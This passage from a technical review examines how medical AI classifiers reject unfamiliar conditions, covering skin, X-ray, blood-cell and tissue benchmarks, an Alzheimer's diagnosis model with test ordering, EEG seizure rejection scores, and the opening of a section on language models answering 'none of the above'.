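| Mahalanobis, many layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| ViM | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer of features | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| OpenMax | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
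| ODIN | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Softmax threshold | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Maximum logit | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

On these medical images, scores based on a network's features did better than scores based on its outputs, which were often no better than guessing. The order is reversed on ImageNet. ViM, which combines both kinds of information, came closest to doing well in both settings, with an average AUROC of 0.81 on the medical images and 0.72 on ImageNet.

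The surgical videos show how the output-based scores fail. When the classifier identified an instrument as a grasper, its average confidence was 79% on familiar videos and 94% on videos of robotic surgery on pigs, so no confidence threshold could reject the unknown cases and keep the familiar ones. The classifier seemed to use "grasper" for any instrument that didn't clearly belong to another class.

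A hospital shouldn't choose a rejection score by its ranking on everyday photographs. But the Mahalanobis score's win doesn't show that feature-based scores are good at recognising new diseases. The score combines distances from many layers of the network, including early layers that respond to edges and colours. It separated cells almost perfectly when both the tumour type and the scanner had changed, but did much worse when only the tumour type changed and the scanner and hospital stayed the same, apparently because it had been detecting the change of scanner.

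This score also relies on examples that a clinic couldn't have for a new disease. It weights the layers using unknown images from the same datasets as the test images.

The best of the other 23 scores reached only 0.66 on the tissue-cell benchmark, compared with 0.56 for the softmax threshold. On Google's skin photographs, where known and unknown conditions came from one collection, the Mahalanobis score did worse than the softmax threshold. Much of the Mahalanobis score's success in *OpenMIBOOD* may be due to unknown images that came from different equipment. Each benchmark also used a single classifier, and Krumpl and colleagues found that the best score can depend on how a network was trained.

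### Giving unknown conditions somewhere to go

Post-hoc scores use the features a network has already learned. Several groups have instead tried to change those features by training the network to pack each known condition into a small region of feature space and leave empty space for anything else.

Open Margin Cosine Loss, from Liu and colleagues, represents each image's features as a vector and gives each known class its own vector. All image vectors have one fixed length and all class vectors another, so a class's score depends only on the cosine of the angle between its vector and the image's. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

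During training, the loss then subtracts a margin from the cosine of the correct class. With a margin of 0.2, an eczema image whose cosine for eczema is 0.7 counts as 0.5. If its cosine for psoriasis is 0.6, training treats the image as misclassified and keeps pulling it towards the eczema arrow. This is meant to produce tight bundles of arrows with wide gaps between them.

Liu and colleagues train the network's last layer to treat the gaps as unknown by adding vectors with random directions, about one for each training image, and labelling them as unknown. In use, the model rejects an image when its highest probability for any known class is low.

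On BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images, thresholding an ordinary cosine classifier gave an AUROC of 0.847. Adding only the margin to the loss raised this to 0.854, adding only the random arrows raised it to 0.868, and adding both raised it to 0.886. The margin may not work as described, because Liu and colleagues set it to −0.1, and in their printed formula a negative margin makes the task easier for the correct class. Either a sign is reversed somewhere or the gain doesn't come from wider gaps.

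The random arrows are also unlike real diseases. The type of network they used normally produces 512 features, and in that many dimensions a random arrow is almost at right angles to any class arrow, with a cosine usually within 0.1 of zero. A lymphoma that looks like eczema would have a much higher cosine with the eczema arrow, and the random arrows provide little training on such cases.

Yu and Shi (2023), in *Centralized Space Learning for open-set computer-aided diagnosis*, try to make stand-ins that are closer to the known conditions. Their method has three steps:

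1. Give each known class a prototype, which is a typical point in feature space. Train the network to place images near their class's prototype and to spread the prototypes around a sphere, leaving the middle empty.
2. Take the features of real training images, shift them slightly at random, and favour the shifted points that lie further from every prototype. A generative network turns these points into artificial images.
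3. Continue training on both real and artificial images, pulling the artificial ones towards the middle of the sphere.

The model rejects an image that is too far from every prototype. Yu and Shi tested this on MURA, a set of X-rays of seven parts of the arm and hand, leaving each body part out of training in turn. The average AUROC was 0.872, compared with 0.734 for a softmax threshold. On skin lesion images, with the six most common types known and 11 rarer types unknown, the AUROC was 0.752, compared with 0.688 for the softmax threshold.

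Most of the gain on X-rays seems to come from the first step, arranging the known classes. In one of the seven splits, the softmax threshold scored 0.753, the first step alone scored 0.859, and the full method, which adds generated stand-ins, scored 0.894. Training a background class on artificial images scored only 0.805. In this split, the first step improved the score about three times as much as adding the stand-ins did.

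A single prototype is a poor summary of a condition with several typical appearances. Pneumonia, for example, may fill one lobe of a lung or appear as scattered patches in both lungs. If these two forms produce features of −4 and 4 on some scale, a single prototype would sit at 0, where there may be no pneumonia cases. An unknown disease at 0 would then match the pneumonia prototype exactly. With multi-prototype learning, the condition can have prototypes at both −4 and 4, and the model measures the distance to the nearer one. The nearest-neighbour score goes furthest, treating every training case as a prototype. But more prototypes cover more of the space, so an unknown disease is more likely to fall close to one of them by chance.

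*UCDSC* (Aditya, Kumar and Shigwan, 2026) fixes the class centres in advance instead of learning them. It places them at the corners of a simplex, a shape whose corners are all the same distance apart, such as an equilateral triangle for three classes. The training loss has one term that pulls each image towards its class's corner, and two further terms.

The first uses auxiliary data, a collection of 300,000 everyday photographs. It requires each known image to be closer to its corner than the everyday photographs are, by at least a chosen margin. The second is an uncertainty penalty, which depends on the known images alone:

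U = distance to the nearest corner / average distance to the other corners

An image at distances of 2, 8 and 8 from three corners has U = 2/8, or 0.25. An image equally far from all three has U = 1. Training lowers U for the known images, which moves them out of the space between the corners.

Adding the two extra terms to Aditya and colleagues' network raised AUROC from 0.842 to 0.899 on BloodMNIST and from 0.695 to 0.748 on a set of skin photographs. They don't compare their method with a softmax threshold, and the nearest equivalent is their network without the two terms.

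### How far to trust the gains

| Method | Images | Basic version | Full method | Unknown classes | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Margin Cosine Loss | BloodMNIST | 0.847 | 0.886 | Four of eight normal cell types | 5 |
| Centralized Space Learning | MURA X-rays | 0.734 | 0.872 | One of seven body parts | 7 |
| Centralized Space Learning | Skin lesions | 0.688 | 0.752 | 11 rarer lesion types | 1 |
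| UCDSC | BloodMNIST | 0.842 | 0.899 | Four of eight normal cell types | 5 |
| UCDSC | Skin photographs | 0.695 | 0.748 | Three of six conditions | 4 |

The known and unknown classes in each row come from the same dataset, so a model is less likely to succeed by recognising a different scanner, as apparently happened with the winning score in *OpenMIBOOD*. Most results are averages over several choices of unknown class, which matters because hands were far harder to reject than any other body part in MURA. Yu and Shi explain that an X-ray of a hand overlaps in content with the known classes "finger" and "wrist". Their skin-lesion result comes from a single split, though it is the more relevant of their two tests.

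The largest gain in the table, 0.138, is for recognising an unfamiliar body part. A hospital could often identify the body part from the X-ray order. The BloodMNIST classes are types of healthy blood cell, so those results don't involve disease either. The gains for skin conditions are 0.064 and 0.053.

In every case, the method's developers also ran the comparison. Liu and colleagues published their class groupings for reuse, which makes it harder for later researchers to pick favourable ones. Aditya and colleagues tried many weights for their two extra terms, and their main results match some of the best combinations. On TissueMNIST, a set of kidney-cell images, AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.74 depending on the weights, and the main result is 0.74. If they chose the weights using the test's unknown classes, a clinic facing a new disease couldn't do the same.

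Adding the uncertainty penalty to the network raised AUROC on kidney cells from 0.705 to 0.743 but lowered closed-set accuracy from 77% to 67%. The classifier also did worse on the area under the OSCR curve, which takes misclassified known cases into account, falling from 0.571 to 0.530.

The small size of the images is another limitation. BloodMNIST and TissueMNIST belong to MedMNIST, a collection that shrinks medical images to 28 by 28 pixels so that researchers can train networks quickly. Shi and colleagues used chest X-rays of 320 by 320 pixels, which have about 130 times as many pixels, and hospital X-rays are larger still. A nodule that spans 3% of the width of an X-ray would be less than one pixel wide at MedMNIST's size. The small images are adequate for comparing training methods, but they may lack the details that distinguish a rare disease from a common one.

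One MedMNIST dataset does include diseases: OCTMNIST, which has cross-sectional scans of healthy retinas and of three retinal conditions. Healthy retinas are always treated as known, so there are only three ways to choose one known disease and two unknown ones, and Liu and colleagues tested them all. Open Margin Cosine Loss had an average AUROC of 0.789, and UCDSC did no better three years later, with 0.781.

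### Sorting unfamiliar images into new categories

Even when a model correctly rejects images of unfamiliar conditions, someone still has to work out what they show. After building the brain-tumour classifier, researchers searched for clusters among the cases it rejected and found new tumour types. Two studies from 2026 try to automate this search for medical images, using an approach called generalized category discovery.

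The approach starts from labelled images of known categories and a large unlabelled pool that mixes known and new categories, rather than from rejected images. It trains a model to assign each unlabelled image to a known category or to one of several new groups. The groups have no names, so researchers score the result using the pairing of groups with true categories that gives the highest accuracy.

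*MedXplore* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) addresses models' tendency to put new diseases into familiar categories. During training, it filters out repetitive background patterns and directs the network to small regions that differ from their surroundings. Like Open Margin Cosine Loss, it uses an angular margin, but it adjusts the margin according to how reliable each labelled image seems.

On Kvasir, a set of images from inside the digestive tract, *MedXplore* (He and colleagues) raised accuracy on new categories to 93.5%, from 66.7% for the method it built on. Most of the improvement came from mistaking fewer images from new categories for known ones. These errors fell from 14.5% of all unlabelled images to 0.8%. Two of the paper's other three datasets show organs from abdominal CT scans, so a "new category" there is an organ, not a disease.

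Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Biomedicine Discovery*, set three harder tasks that are closer to clinical ones. In the first, the known classes are common diseases and the new ones are rare diseases. In the second, the known classes are several kinds of normal tissue, and the model has to discover the abnormal ones. In the third, the known classes are some subtypes of a disease family, and the model has to find the others. The images come from endoscopy, tissue slides, blood smears and skin.

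A component added to three existing discovery methods removes an image's dominant pattern, such as normal anatomy, and gives more weight to what is left. With the best of the three methods, it raised average accuracy on new categories from 52% to 54% for rare diseases, from 47% to 56% for abnormal tissue, and from 50% to 53% for new subtypes. With another, accuracy fell slightly for abnormal tissue and new subtypes. Skin lesions were the hardest, with only 21% of images from new subtypes placed in the right group.

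Both studies give the model the number of categories in advance. A hospital wouldn't know this number, and a wrong one could split one disease into two groups or merge two diseases into one. The methods also need several images of a new disease before they can form a group, so they can't help the first patient who has it. Tang and colleagues intend the groups as a starting point for experts, who would check, name, merge or split them.

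Applying these methods to rejected images would be harder still, because those images would include the rejection method's mistakes, including many images of ordinary diseases. And if a chest X-ray model accepts nine out of ten unseen diseases, as in Ge and Wang's tests, most of the images worth discovering would never be rejected.

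## Neurological patients: Alzheimer's disease and seizure types

Doctors usually diagnose neurological diseases from a combination of interviews, memory tests, brain scans and recordings of brain activity rather than a single image, and different patients have different tests. Two studies of open-set classification on such records reached very different conclusions. *OpenClinicalAI* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that rejected 94% of unknown cases and still diagnosed most known ones correctly. Targol Bakhtiarvand, Terrance Boult and colleagues tested seven rejection scores on seizures in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* and found that all of them detected unfamiliar types poorly.

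### A model that chooses which tests to order

OpenClinicalAI has two known conditions, Alzheimer's disease and normal cognition. Its data come from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running study that follows older people through repeated visits. Huang and colleagues used 9,593 visits by 2,127 people and treated each visit as a separate case. The model can use 13 kinds of information, including interviews, cognitive tests, MRI scans, genes and spinal fluid. It handles each visit in four steps:

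1. Read the person's basic information and history, and compute the probabilities of Alzheimer's disease, normal cognition and "unknown".
2. If one of these probabilities reaches its threshold (0.95 for each known condition), give that answer.
3. Otherwise, recommend one or more further tests, leaving out any that the hospital cannot do. If this leaves none, choose a cheap, common test instead.
4. Add the results and return to step 2. If no tests remain, reject the case.

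The model learns which tests to recommend by comparing its predictions for the same visit with and without each test. A test receives a reward if it raises the probability of the right diagnosis and lowers the probability of the wrong one. A visit with many test results provides many combinations to compare, so 3,986 training visits yielded 180,682 training examples.

On the test set, OpenClinicalAI required an MRI scan at 31% of visits, while the baseline model required one at every visit. Unknown cases went through more tests than known ones, because testing continues until the model is confident or no tests remain. The model required an MRI scan for 34% of unknown cases and 12% of known ones, and spinal fluid for 5% of unknown cases and 0.3% of known ones. Collecting spinal fluid means putting a needle into the lower back, so for some patients a rejection involves an unpleasant procedure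 as well as a referral.

These figures come from old records, so the model could only request tests whose results were already on file. Huang and colleagues treated a missing result as a test the hospital couldn't perform. But a doctor may have skipped the test because it seemed unnecessary, in which case the missing result could be a clue to the diagnosis.

### Results against the baseline and OpenMax

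The unknown cases were 1,082 people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), whose memory or thinking has declined but who don't have dementia, and 280 people with significant memory concern (SMC), who worry about their memory but score normally on tests. The training data included no visits with either label.

The table compares OpenClinicalAI with the baseline, which uses only MRI scans, and with FCN-MLP, an earlier model that combines MRI scans with interviews and cognitive tests. OpenMax lowers a model's score for a condition when a case is unusually far from that condition's typical pattern.

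| Model | Alzheimer's correctly diagnosed | Normal correctly diagnosed | Unknown rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with a threshold | 54.83% | 33.33% | 88.88% |
| FCN-MLP with a threshold | 91.93% | 90.00% | 14.64% |
| FCN-MLP with OpenMax | 73.15% | 66.47% | 57.95% |
| OpenClinicalAI without its OpenMax step | 93.28% | 76.84% | 34.33% |
| OpenClinicalAI | 84.92% | 81.27% | 93.96% |

The baseline rejects most unknown cases, but it also rejects many known ones. FCN-MLP with a threshold rejects fewer known cases but accepts many unknown ones. Adding OpenMax to FCN-MLP and five scan-based models increased the share of unknown cases each rejected, but only to between 14% and 58%, and all six models then diagnosed fewer known cases correctly.

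Some of these differences come from where each model's threshold was set, but OpenClinicalAI also did better on AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. For separating normal visits from all others, including the unknown ones, its AUROC was 0.993, compared with 0.878 for the baseline and 0.742 for FCN-MLP with a threshold. For separating Alzheimer's visits from all others, its AUROC was 0.950, compared with 0.840 for the baseline and 0.917 for FCN-MLP with a threshold.

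OpenClinicalAI's reported overall accuracy of 92.47% is only about six points above the 86.6% that a model would score by rejecting everyone, because 4,637 of the 5,353 test visits were unknown cases. It correctly diagnosed about 593 of the 716 known visits, a correct classification rate (CCR) of 83%, but also gave a known diagnosis to about 280 unknown ones, so roughly a third of its diagnoses were wrong. That share would be much smaller in a clinic where most people had either Alzheimer's disease or normal cognition.

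### How OpenAPMax recognises an unknown case

*OpenAPMax* (Huang, Guan and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper to OpenClinicalAI, gives more detail about the rejection step. It uses the same data and reports the same rates to within a tenth of a percentage point, so the two papers probably describe the same rejection method.

For each of 14 indicators from interviews and routine cognitive tests, OpenAPMax sets one range that is usual for people with Alzheimer's disease and another for people with normal cognition. Some ranges come from diagnostic guidelines, and the others run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of each group. OpenAPMax then compares a person's indicators with each group's ranges, marking an indicator 0 if it is inside the range and 1 if it is outside. Huang and colleagues call the resulting set of zeros and ones for each group an abnormal pattern. OpenAPMax clusters the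 patterns of each known condition, to allow for subtypes, and measures how far a new person's pattern is from the cluster centres. As in OpenMax, it then converts this distance into a probability that the person is an outlier.

The Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test scored out of 30, shows why this works on people with MCI. The Alzheimer's range is 0 to 23 and the normal range is 26 to 30, so a score of 24 or 25 counts as abnormal for either diagnosis. The gap is much wider on a 12-question survey about changes in memory, which is scored from 12 to 60. Its normal range ends at about 13.6 and its Alzheimer's range begins at about 32. Anyone with several scores in gaps like these will be far from both known groups.

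Converting the indicators to zeros and ones seems to matter. When Huang and colleagues measured distances using all the interview and cognitive data, the unknown cases overlapped heavily with the known ones. Using only the 14 indicators reduced the overlap somewhat, and using the abnormal patterns reduced it much more. On records with varied combinations of tests, ordinary OpenMax rejected 29% of unknown cases and OpenAPMax rejected 94%.

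With OpenAPMax added, five existing models rejected between 97% and 99.6% of unknown cases. Four of these models diagnose from scans alone, but their results don't show that a scan can reveal an unknown condition, because OpenAPMax gave each model access to 14 indicators from interviews and cognitive tests. In some versions, rejecting more cases also meant fewer correct diagnoses. Using only interviews and cognitive tests, OpenAPMax rejected 99% of unknown cases but correctly diagnosed only 57% of people with Alzheimer's disease.

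### Is mild cognitive impairment an unknown condition?

MCI is absent from the training labels, so it meets the formal definition of an unknown condition. But ADNI's *Diagnostic Cohorts* describes it as "an intermediate stage in the progression to dementia", and the same person can move from normal cognition to MCI and then to Alzheimer's disease. Rejecting someone with MCI is therefore closer to flagging an uncertain case between two known conditions than to detecting a new disease. This can still be useful, since people with early decline need a proper assessment. However, MCI was also the most common label in the dataset, so a developer with those records would normally train the model to diagnose it.

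The test scores create a more serious problem because ADNI uses some of them to assign the labels. According to ADNI's *Study Cohort Information*, the global score on the Clinical Dementia Rating must be 0 for the normal group, 0.5 for the MCI group, and 0.5 or 1 for the dementia group. The criteria also include the Mini-Mental State Examination and a story-recall test. OpenAPMax's 14 indicators include the Mini-Mental State Examination and another score from the Clinical Dementia Rating. The method can therefore reconstruct some of the rule that defined the unknown group, but not all of it, because MCI and dementia overlap on these scales and clinicians also use their own judgement.

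The SMC group raises a different difficulty. ADNI defined this group by a score of 0 on the Clinical Dementia Rating, normal cognitive results and a concern about memory, measured with the same questionnaire that supplies two of OpenAPMax's indicators. ADNI later dropped the category and moved SMC participants who stayed in the study and did not meet the criteria for MCI into the normal group. If a model diagnosed these participants as normal, Huang and colleagues would count an error, even though ADNI now classifies them as normal too. SMC accounts for only 6% of the unknown visits, so a model could accept all of them and still reject the other 94%.

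The test includes no disease other than Alzheimer's that causes dementia. ADNI screens out people whose symptoms probably come from frontotemporal dementia, Parkinson's disease or a severe stroke. Someone with advanced frontotemporal dementia could score in the Alzheimer's range on most of the 14 indicators, because the indicators mainly measure the severity of impairment, not its cause. OpenAPMax might then classify the case as Alzheimer's disease instead of rejecting it. Its high rejection rate for MCI is not evidence for or against this possibility.

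*Domain-Adaptive Diagnosis of Lewy Body Disease with Transferability Aware Transformer* (2025) uses a more relevant design. Its classifier learns to distinguish normal cognition from MCI, and the condition to reject is Lewy body disease, a different cause of dementia. The method rejects a case when the entropy of the two probabilities is high. Entropy peaks at 0.69 when both probabilities are 50% and falls to 0.33 when they are 90% and 10%. But a person on the border between normal cognition and MCI would also get probabilities near 50%, so the method could easily reject early decline as Lewy body disease. The disease also wasn't entirely new to the model, because the training data included people who had it, although the classifier learned its two labels from other subjects.

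### Eight types of seizure

The seizure study uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The recordings come from a public collection at Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues divided recordings from 206 patients into 11,296 windows of 15 seconds each. They treated a seizure type as known if it occurred in at least 12 patients.

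| Known types | Unknown types |
|---|---|
| Focal non-specific: begins in one part of the brain, with no clearer label | Absence: a brief loss of awareness |
| Generalised non-specific: involves both sides from the start, with no clearer label | Tonic: the muscles stiffen |
| Complex partial: focal, with impaired awareness | Simple partial: focal, with awareness intact |
| Tonic-clonic: stiffening followed by jerking | Myoclonic: sudden, brief jerks |

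Only 17 patients had the unknown seizure types. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues excluded four others who had both known and unknown types, and put each remaining patient with known types into only one of the training, validation and test sets.

The researchers started with a network of about 17 million parameters that had already been trained on 10,000 unlabelled recordings to learn general patterns in EEG. One part of the network processes the raw signal, another processes a map of how strong each frequency is over time, and a third combines the two. They then trained about 17% of the parameters to classify seizure types. Thirty of the 206 patients also appeared in the unlabelled recordings, so the network had already been trained on some of their brain activity, but not on their seizure labels.

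In each of the main experiment's four rounds, Bakhtiarvand and colleagues withheld one of the four known types, trained a new classifier on the other three, and tested whether it could reject both the withheld type and the four rare types. They set each score's threshold to reject 5% of known windows from the validation patients. They also measured performance at fixed false acceptance rates.

These labels, like the Alzheimer's ones, don't separate known from unknown conditions cleanly. A simple partial seizure is a focal seizure, so the answer "focal non-specific" is imprecise but not really wrong. Simple and complex partial seizures differ in whether the person stays aware, which an EEG doesn't record directly. Tests on everyday photographs have similar overlaps. *COSTARR* cites a finding that almost 60% of the images in one popular set of "unknown" photographs overlapped with ImageNet's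 known categories. Such overlap can make a rejection score look worse than it is.

### GHOST and COSTARR

The seven scores were softmax confidence, the maximum logit, energy, Mahalanobis, nearest neighbour and two newer ones, GHOST and COSTARR. Both newer scores are designed to detect unusual features not apparent from the classifier's raw score.

A raw score is a weighted sum of features. If a feature doesn't help identify a class, training gives it a weight near zero for that class, so an extreme value hardly changes the score. Suppose a tonic-clonic class has weights of 1, 1 and 0 for three features, and its training cases average 3, 3 and 0. Patient A has feature values of 4, 2 and 0, and patient B has 3, 3 and 8. Both get a raw score of 6, so the maximum logit doesn't distinguish them, even though B's third feature is far outside the usual range.

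Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, divide the raw score by a measure of how unusual the features are. For the predicted class k, with average μ and standard deviation σ for each feature φ, the score is

GHOST(x) = raw score of class k / sum over all features of |φ − μ| / σ

If every standard deviation is 1, patient A's features differ from the averages by 1, 1 and 0, so A's GHOST score is 6/2, or 3. Patient B's differ by 0, 0 and 8, giving 6/8, or 0.75. With a threshold of 2, the classifier would accept A and reject B.

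The calculation assumes that each feature follows a bell curve within a class. It needs only an average and a standard deviation per feature, which helps when cases are scarce. Unlike the standard Mahalanobis score, it allows each class its own spread, but it ignores correlations between features.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also wanted rejection to affect all classes more equally. A stricter threshold usually reduces correct answers much more for some known classes than for others. They measured this unevenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the CCR across classes divided by its average. On ImageNet, at a false acceptance rate of 10%, the coefficient was 0.17 to 0.36 for GHOST and 0.38 to 0.60 for softmax confidence. In the main tests, GHOST's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.95. GHOST did poorly on DenseNet-121, the least accurate of four networks they compared,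 where more of the features did not follow a bell curve.

*COSTARR* compares two lists of numbers with the average for the predicted class: the features themselves, and the features after multiplication by the class's weights. Its score is

COSTARR(x) = rescaled raw score × (1 + cosine) / 2

The rescaled raw score lies between 0 and 1. The cosine measures how closely the combined list points in the same direction as the class average. Patient A's combined list is 4, 2, 0, 4, 2, 0, and the class average is 3, 3, 0, 3, 3, 0. Their cosine is 0.95, which makes the second factor 0.97. Patient B's list is 3, 3, 8, 3, 3, 0, which has a cosine of 0.6 and a factor of 0.8, so B looks less familiar than A if their raw scores are the same.

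Rabinowitz and colleagues interpret this score as an estimate of the probability that a case belongs to a known class and the predicted class is right. This interpretation assumes that the classifier is accurate. If the classifier puts a known case in the wrong class, COSTARR compares it with the wrong average and tends to reject it. On ImageNet, with unknown photographs chosen to avoid overlap, the area under the curve of CCR against false acceptance was 0.70 to 0.81 for COSTARR and 0.66 to 0.76 for softmax confidence, depending on the network.

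### Results on unfamiliar seizures

The table averages the four rounds and three random divisions of the patients. The CCR figures are for a false acceptance rate of 10%.

| Score | AUROC, rare types | CCR, rare types | AUROC, withheld type | CCR, withheld type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Energy | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
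| Maximum logit | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| COSTARR | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| GHOST | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

The Mahalanobis score had the best AUROC for the rare types and the worst for the withheld ones. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues don't claim a reliable ranking, because the gaps between the leading scores were about as large as the variation between random divisions. The choice of training types mattered more than the choice of score. AUROC for the rare types reached 0.78 when the classifier was not trained on generalised non-specific seizures, but was between 0.48 and 0.55 when it was not trained on tonic-clonic ones.

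Closed-set accuracy averaged between 0.55 and 0.74, depending on which seizure type was withheld. Without rejection, the classifier would correctly label about 65 of every 100 windows of known types. With the Mahalanobis score set to accept 10% of rare-type windows, it would accept and correctly label only 26. An uninformative score would leave about 6 or 7, so the Mahalanobis score did help separate known types from rare ones. But keeping 95% of the correct labels would mean accepting 76% of the rare-type windows with the Mahalanobis score, and at least 82% with any of the other scores.

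GHOST and COSTARR, both of which Boult helped to develop, did no better than the energy score. The benchmark's description of GHOST includes an additional term for how well the features fit the class's bell curves, so its version may differ slightly from the original. The classifier is a more likely reason for the disappointing results, because both methods depend on the predicted class, which was often wrong here, and more accurate classifiers tend to be better at rejection.

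### New seizures and new patients

EEG differs from person to person, so a score might flag a recording because the patient, rather than the seizure type, is unfamiliar. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues could check for this because many patients had more than one type of seizure. When they withheld generalised non-specific seizures, for example, about a quarter of the withheld windows came from 27 patients whose other seizures were in the training data. If a score responds only to the type of seizure, it should detect the withheld type equally well in familiar and unfamiliar patients.

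| Withheld type | Energy, new patients | Energy, familiar patients | GHOST, new patients | GHOST, familiar patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal non-specific | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Generalised non-specific | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Complex partial | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Tonic-clonic | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

For generalised non-specific seizures, both scores had a higher AUROC in new patients than in familiar ones, where the energy score did little better than chance. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues conclude that part of the apparent success may come from detecting new patients. Focal non-specific seizures don't show this pattern, but neither score detected them well. The other two comparisons include only five and three familiar patients.

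The effect may inflate the main results less than this suggests, because the known seizures in the test also came from patients outside the training data. Training on a patient's other data may instead have made that patient's withheld seizures look too normal. If so, a model that a clinic fine-tunes on its own patients could miss a new type of seizure in one of them.

Results for the rare types are harder to interpret because none of their patients appeared in training, and those patients may differ from the others in age or medication. Absence seizures, for instance, mostly affect children, whose EEG looks different from an adult's. A score could reflect those differences rather than anything unusual about the seizure. Comparing seizure types within the same patient would be a fairer test, but the study excluded the only four patients who had both known and unknown types.

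### Rejection varies widely between patients

An average rejection rate can hide large differences between patients. For each new patient with at least five windows of a withheld type, Bakhtiarvand and colleagues calculated the share of those windows rejected at a threshold that also rejected 10% of known windows. They then calculated the coefficient of variation of these shares across patients. The coefficient would be 0 if every patient had the same rejection rate, and about 1.7 if three patients had no windows rejected and a fourth had 40% rejected.

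In the study it ranged from 0.7 to 1.8. Most patients had rejection rates near zero, and a few had many windows rejected. All of these windows showed a seizure type the model had never learned, so a low rate means the model mislabeled almost all of that patient's windows. Better average performance might help only the few patients whose seizures the model already tends to reject.

GHOST had a lower coefficient of variation than the energy score for three of the four withheld seizure types (1.14 against 1.42 for complex partial seizures, for example). But none of the differences in patients' rejection rates was statistically significant, and the comparisons involved as few as eight patients. On ImageNet, GHOST's advantage was that it reduced differences between known classes, which gave little reason to assume it would also reduce differences between people.

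All of these results are uncertain because the test sets for complex partial and tonic-clonic seizures had only three to five patients each, and three random divisions give at best a rough idea of the variation. Closed-set accuracy in individual runs ranged from 0.43 to 0.86. The study used a single pretrained network and only post-hoc scores, so it doesn't show whether a background class or another method that trains on extra conditions would do better. It also scored each 15-second window separately, whereas a doctor would judge the whole seizure. Combining windows might be more reliable.

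### Why the two studies differ

OpenClinicalAI had a CCR of 83% with a false acceptance rate of 6%. In the seizure study, no score averaged a CCR above 26% at a false acceptance rate of 10%. This difference is probably due mostly to the information each model received. OpenClinicalAI could use some of the same test scores that ADNI used to define its groups, while the seizure classifier had only EEG, which may not contain everything that distinguishes one seizure type from another.

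The known conditions were also much easier to tell apart in the Alzheimer's study than in the seizure study. Without unknown cases, OpenClinicalAI was 96.5% accurate. It only had to distinguish the two ends of a range of impairment, and most of the unknown cases fell between them. In the seizure study, two of the known types are broad labels for seizures that doctors cannot classify more precisely, so there is no clear gap between known types where an unknown type would fall.

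OpenAPMax also has the advantage of using medical knowledge about Alzheimer's disease, while the seven seizure scores are general-purpose. A similar method for seizures might use the patient's age, awareness and movements as well as the EEG. But the ranges in OpenAPMax are particularly well suited to finding people between normal cognition and Alzheimer's disease, and may be much less useful for a disease with a different cause.

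The studies also divided patients differently. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues kept the known-type patients in their training and test sets separate. In the Alzheimer's study, someone whose diagnosis changed could appear in more than one set, so the three sets total 2,558 people although only 2,127 took part. This overlap probably doesn't explain the high rejection rate, since people who were also in the training set should be harder to reject, but it makes the result harder to apply to new patients.

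Testing OpenAPMax on people with frontotemporal dementia or Lewy body disease, matched to the Alzheimer's patients for severity, would show whether it can recognise a different disease. Repeating the test without the scores that ADNI uses to assign its labels would show how much OpenAPMax's success depends on those scores.

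## Language models offered "none of the above"

Each classifier in the earlier studies could identify only the conditions it was trained on. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are not limited to a fixed list of conditions. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text, including medical books and journals, which describe nearly every named disease. A general-purpose language model can therefore describe mycosis fungoides, the lymphoma that the rash model misclassified as eczema, although nobody trained it to classify skin conditions.

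The list of answers may still be incomplete. Suppose a clinic's software gives a language model the lymphoma patient's notes and asks it to choose between eczema, psoriasis and ringworm. The right disease is in the model's training text but not among the options, so the model should reject all three. Papers on language models usually call this abstention. The option "none of the above" resembles a background class, but developers don't have to train the model on extra conditions to use it, because the model can interpret the words.

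In principle, noticing that the correct diagnosis is missing from a list is easier than detecting a condition the model was never trained on. The rash model has to detect that a photograph is unfamiliar, whereas a language model can work out the diagnosis and then check whether it is on the list. If the language model picks eczema when the patient has lymphoma, it either failed to identify the lymphoma or identified it and still chose from the list.

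### What the different tests measure

Researchers have tested rejection in language models by changing exam questions in several ways.

| Change to the question | What the model lacks | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the right answer from the options | An option | "None of the above" |
| Remove important details about the patient | Information | Ask for more information |
| Ask about something absent from the training text | Knowledge | "I don't know" |

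Only the last change simulates an unknown condition, and it is the rarest in the literature. Most studies remove the right answer from the options. Their results apply directly to software that makes a model choose from a fixed list, such as diagnostic codes, but are weaker evidence of how a model would handle new diseases. A model that picks a wrong option when it could have named the right one will probably do no better with a disease it has never encountered. But a model that is good at rejecting incomplete lists might do so only because it recognises the missing disease.

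A direct test would use a disease that doctors first described after the model's training cutoff. Zadorozhny and colleagues ran a similar test with COVID-19, using models trained on intensive-care records.

### Exam questions with the right answer removed

MedQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Vals AI has stopped adding new models to its *MedQA* ranking, last updated in April 2026, because scores have reached a ceiling, with the best at 96.5%.

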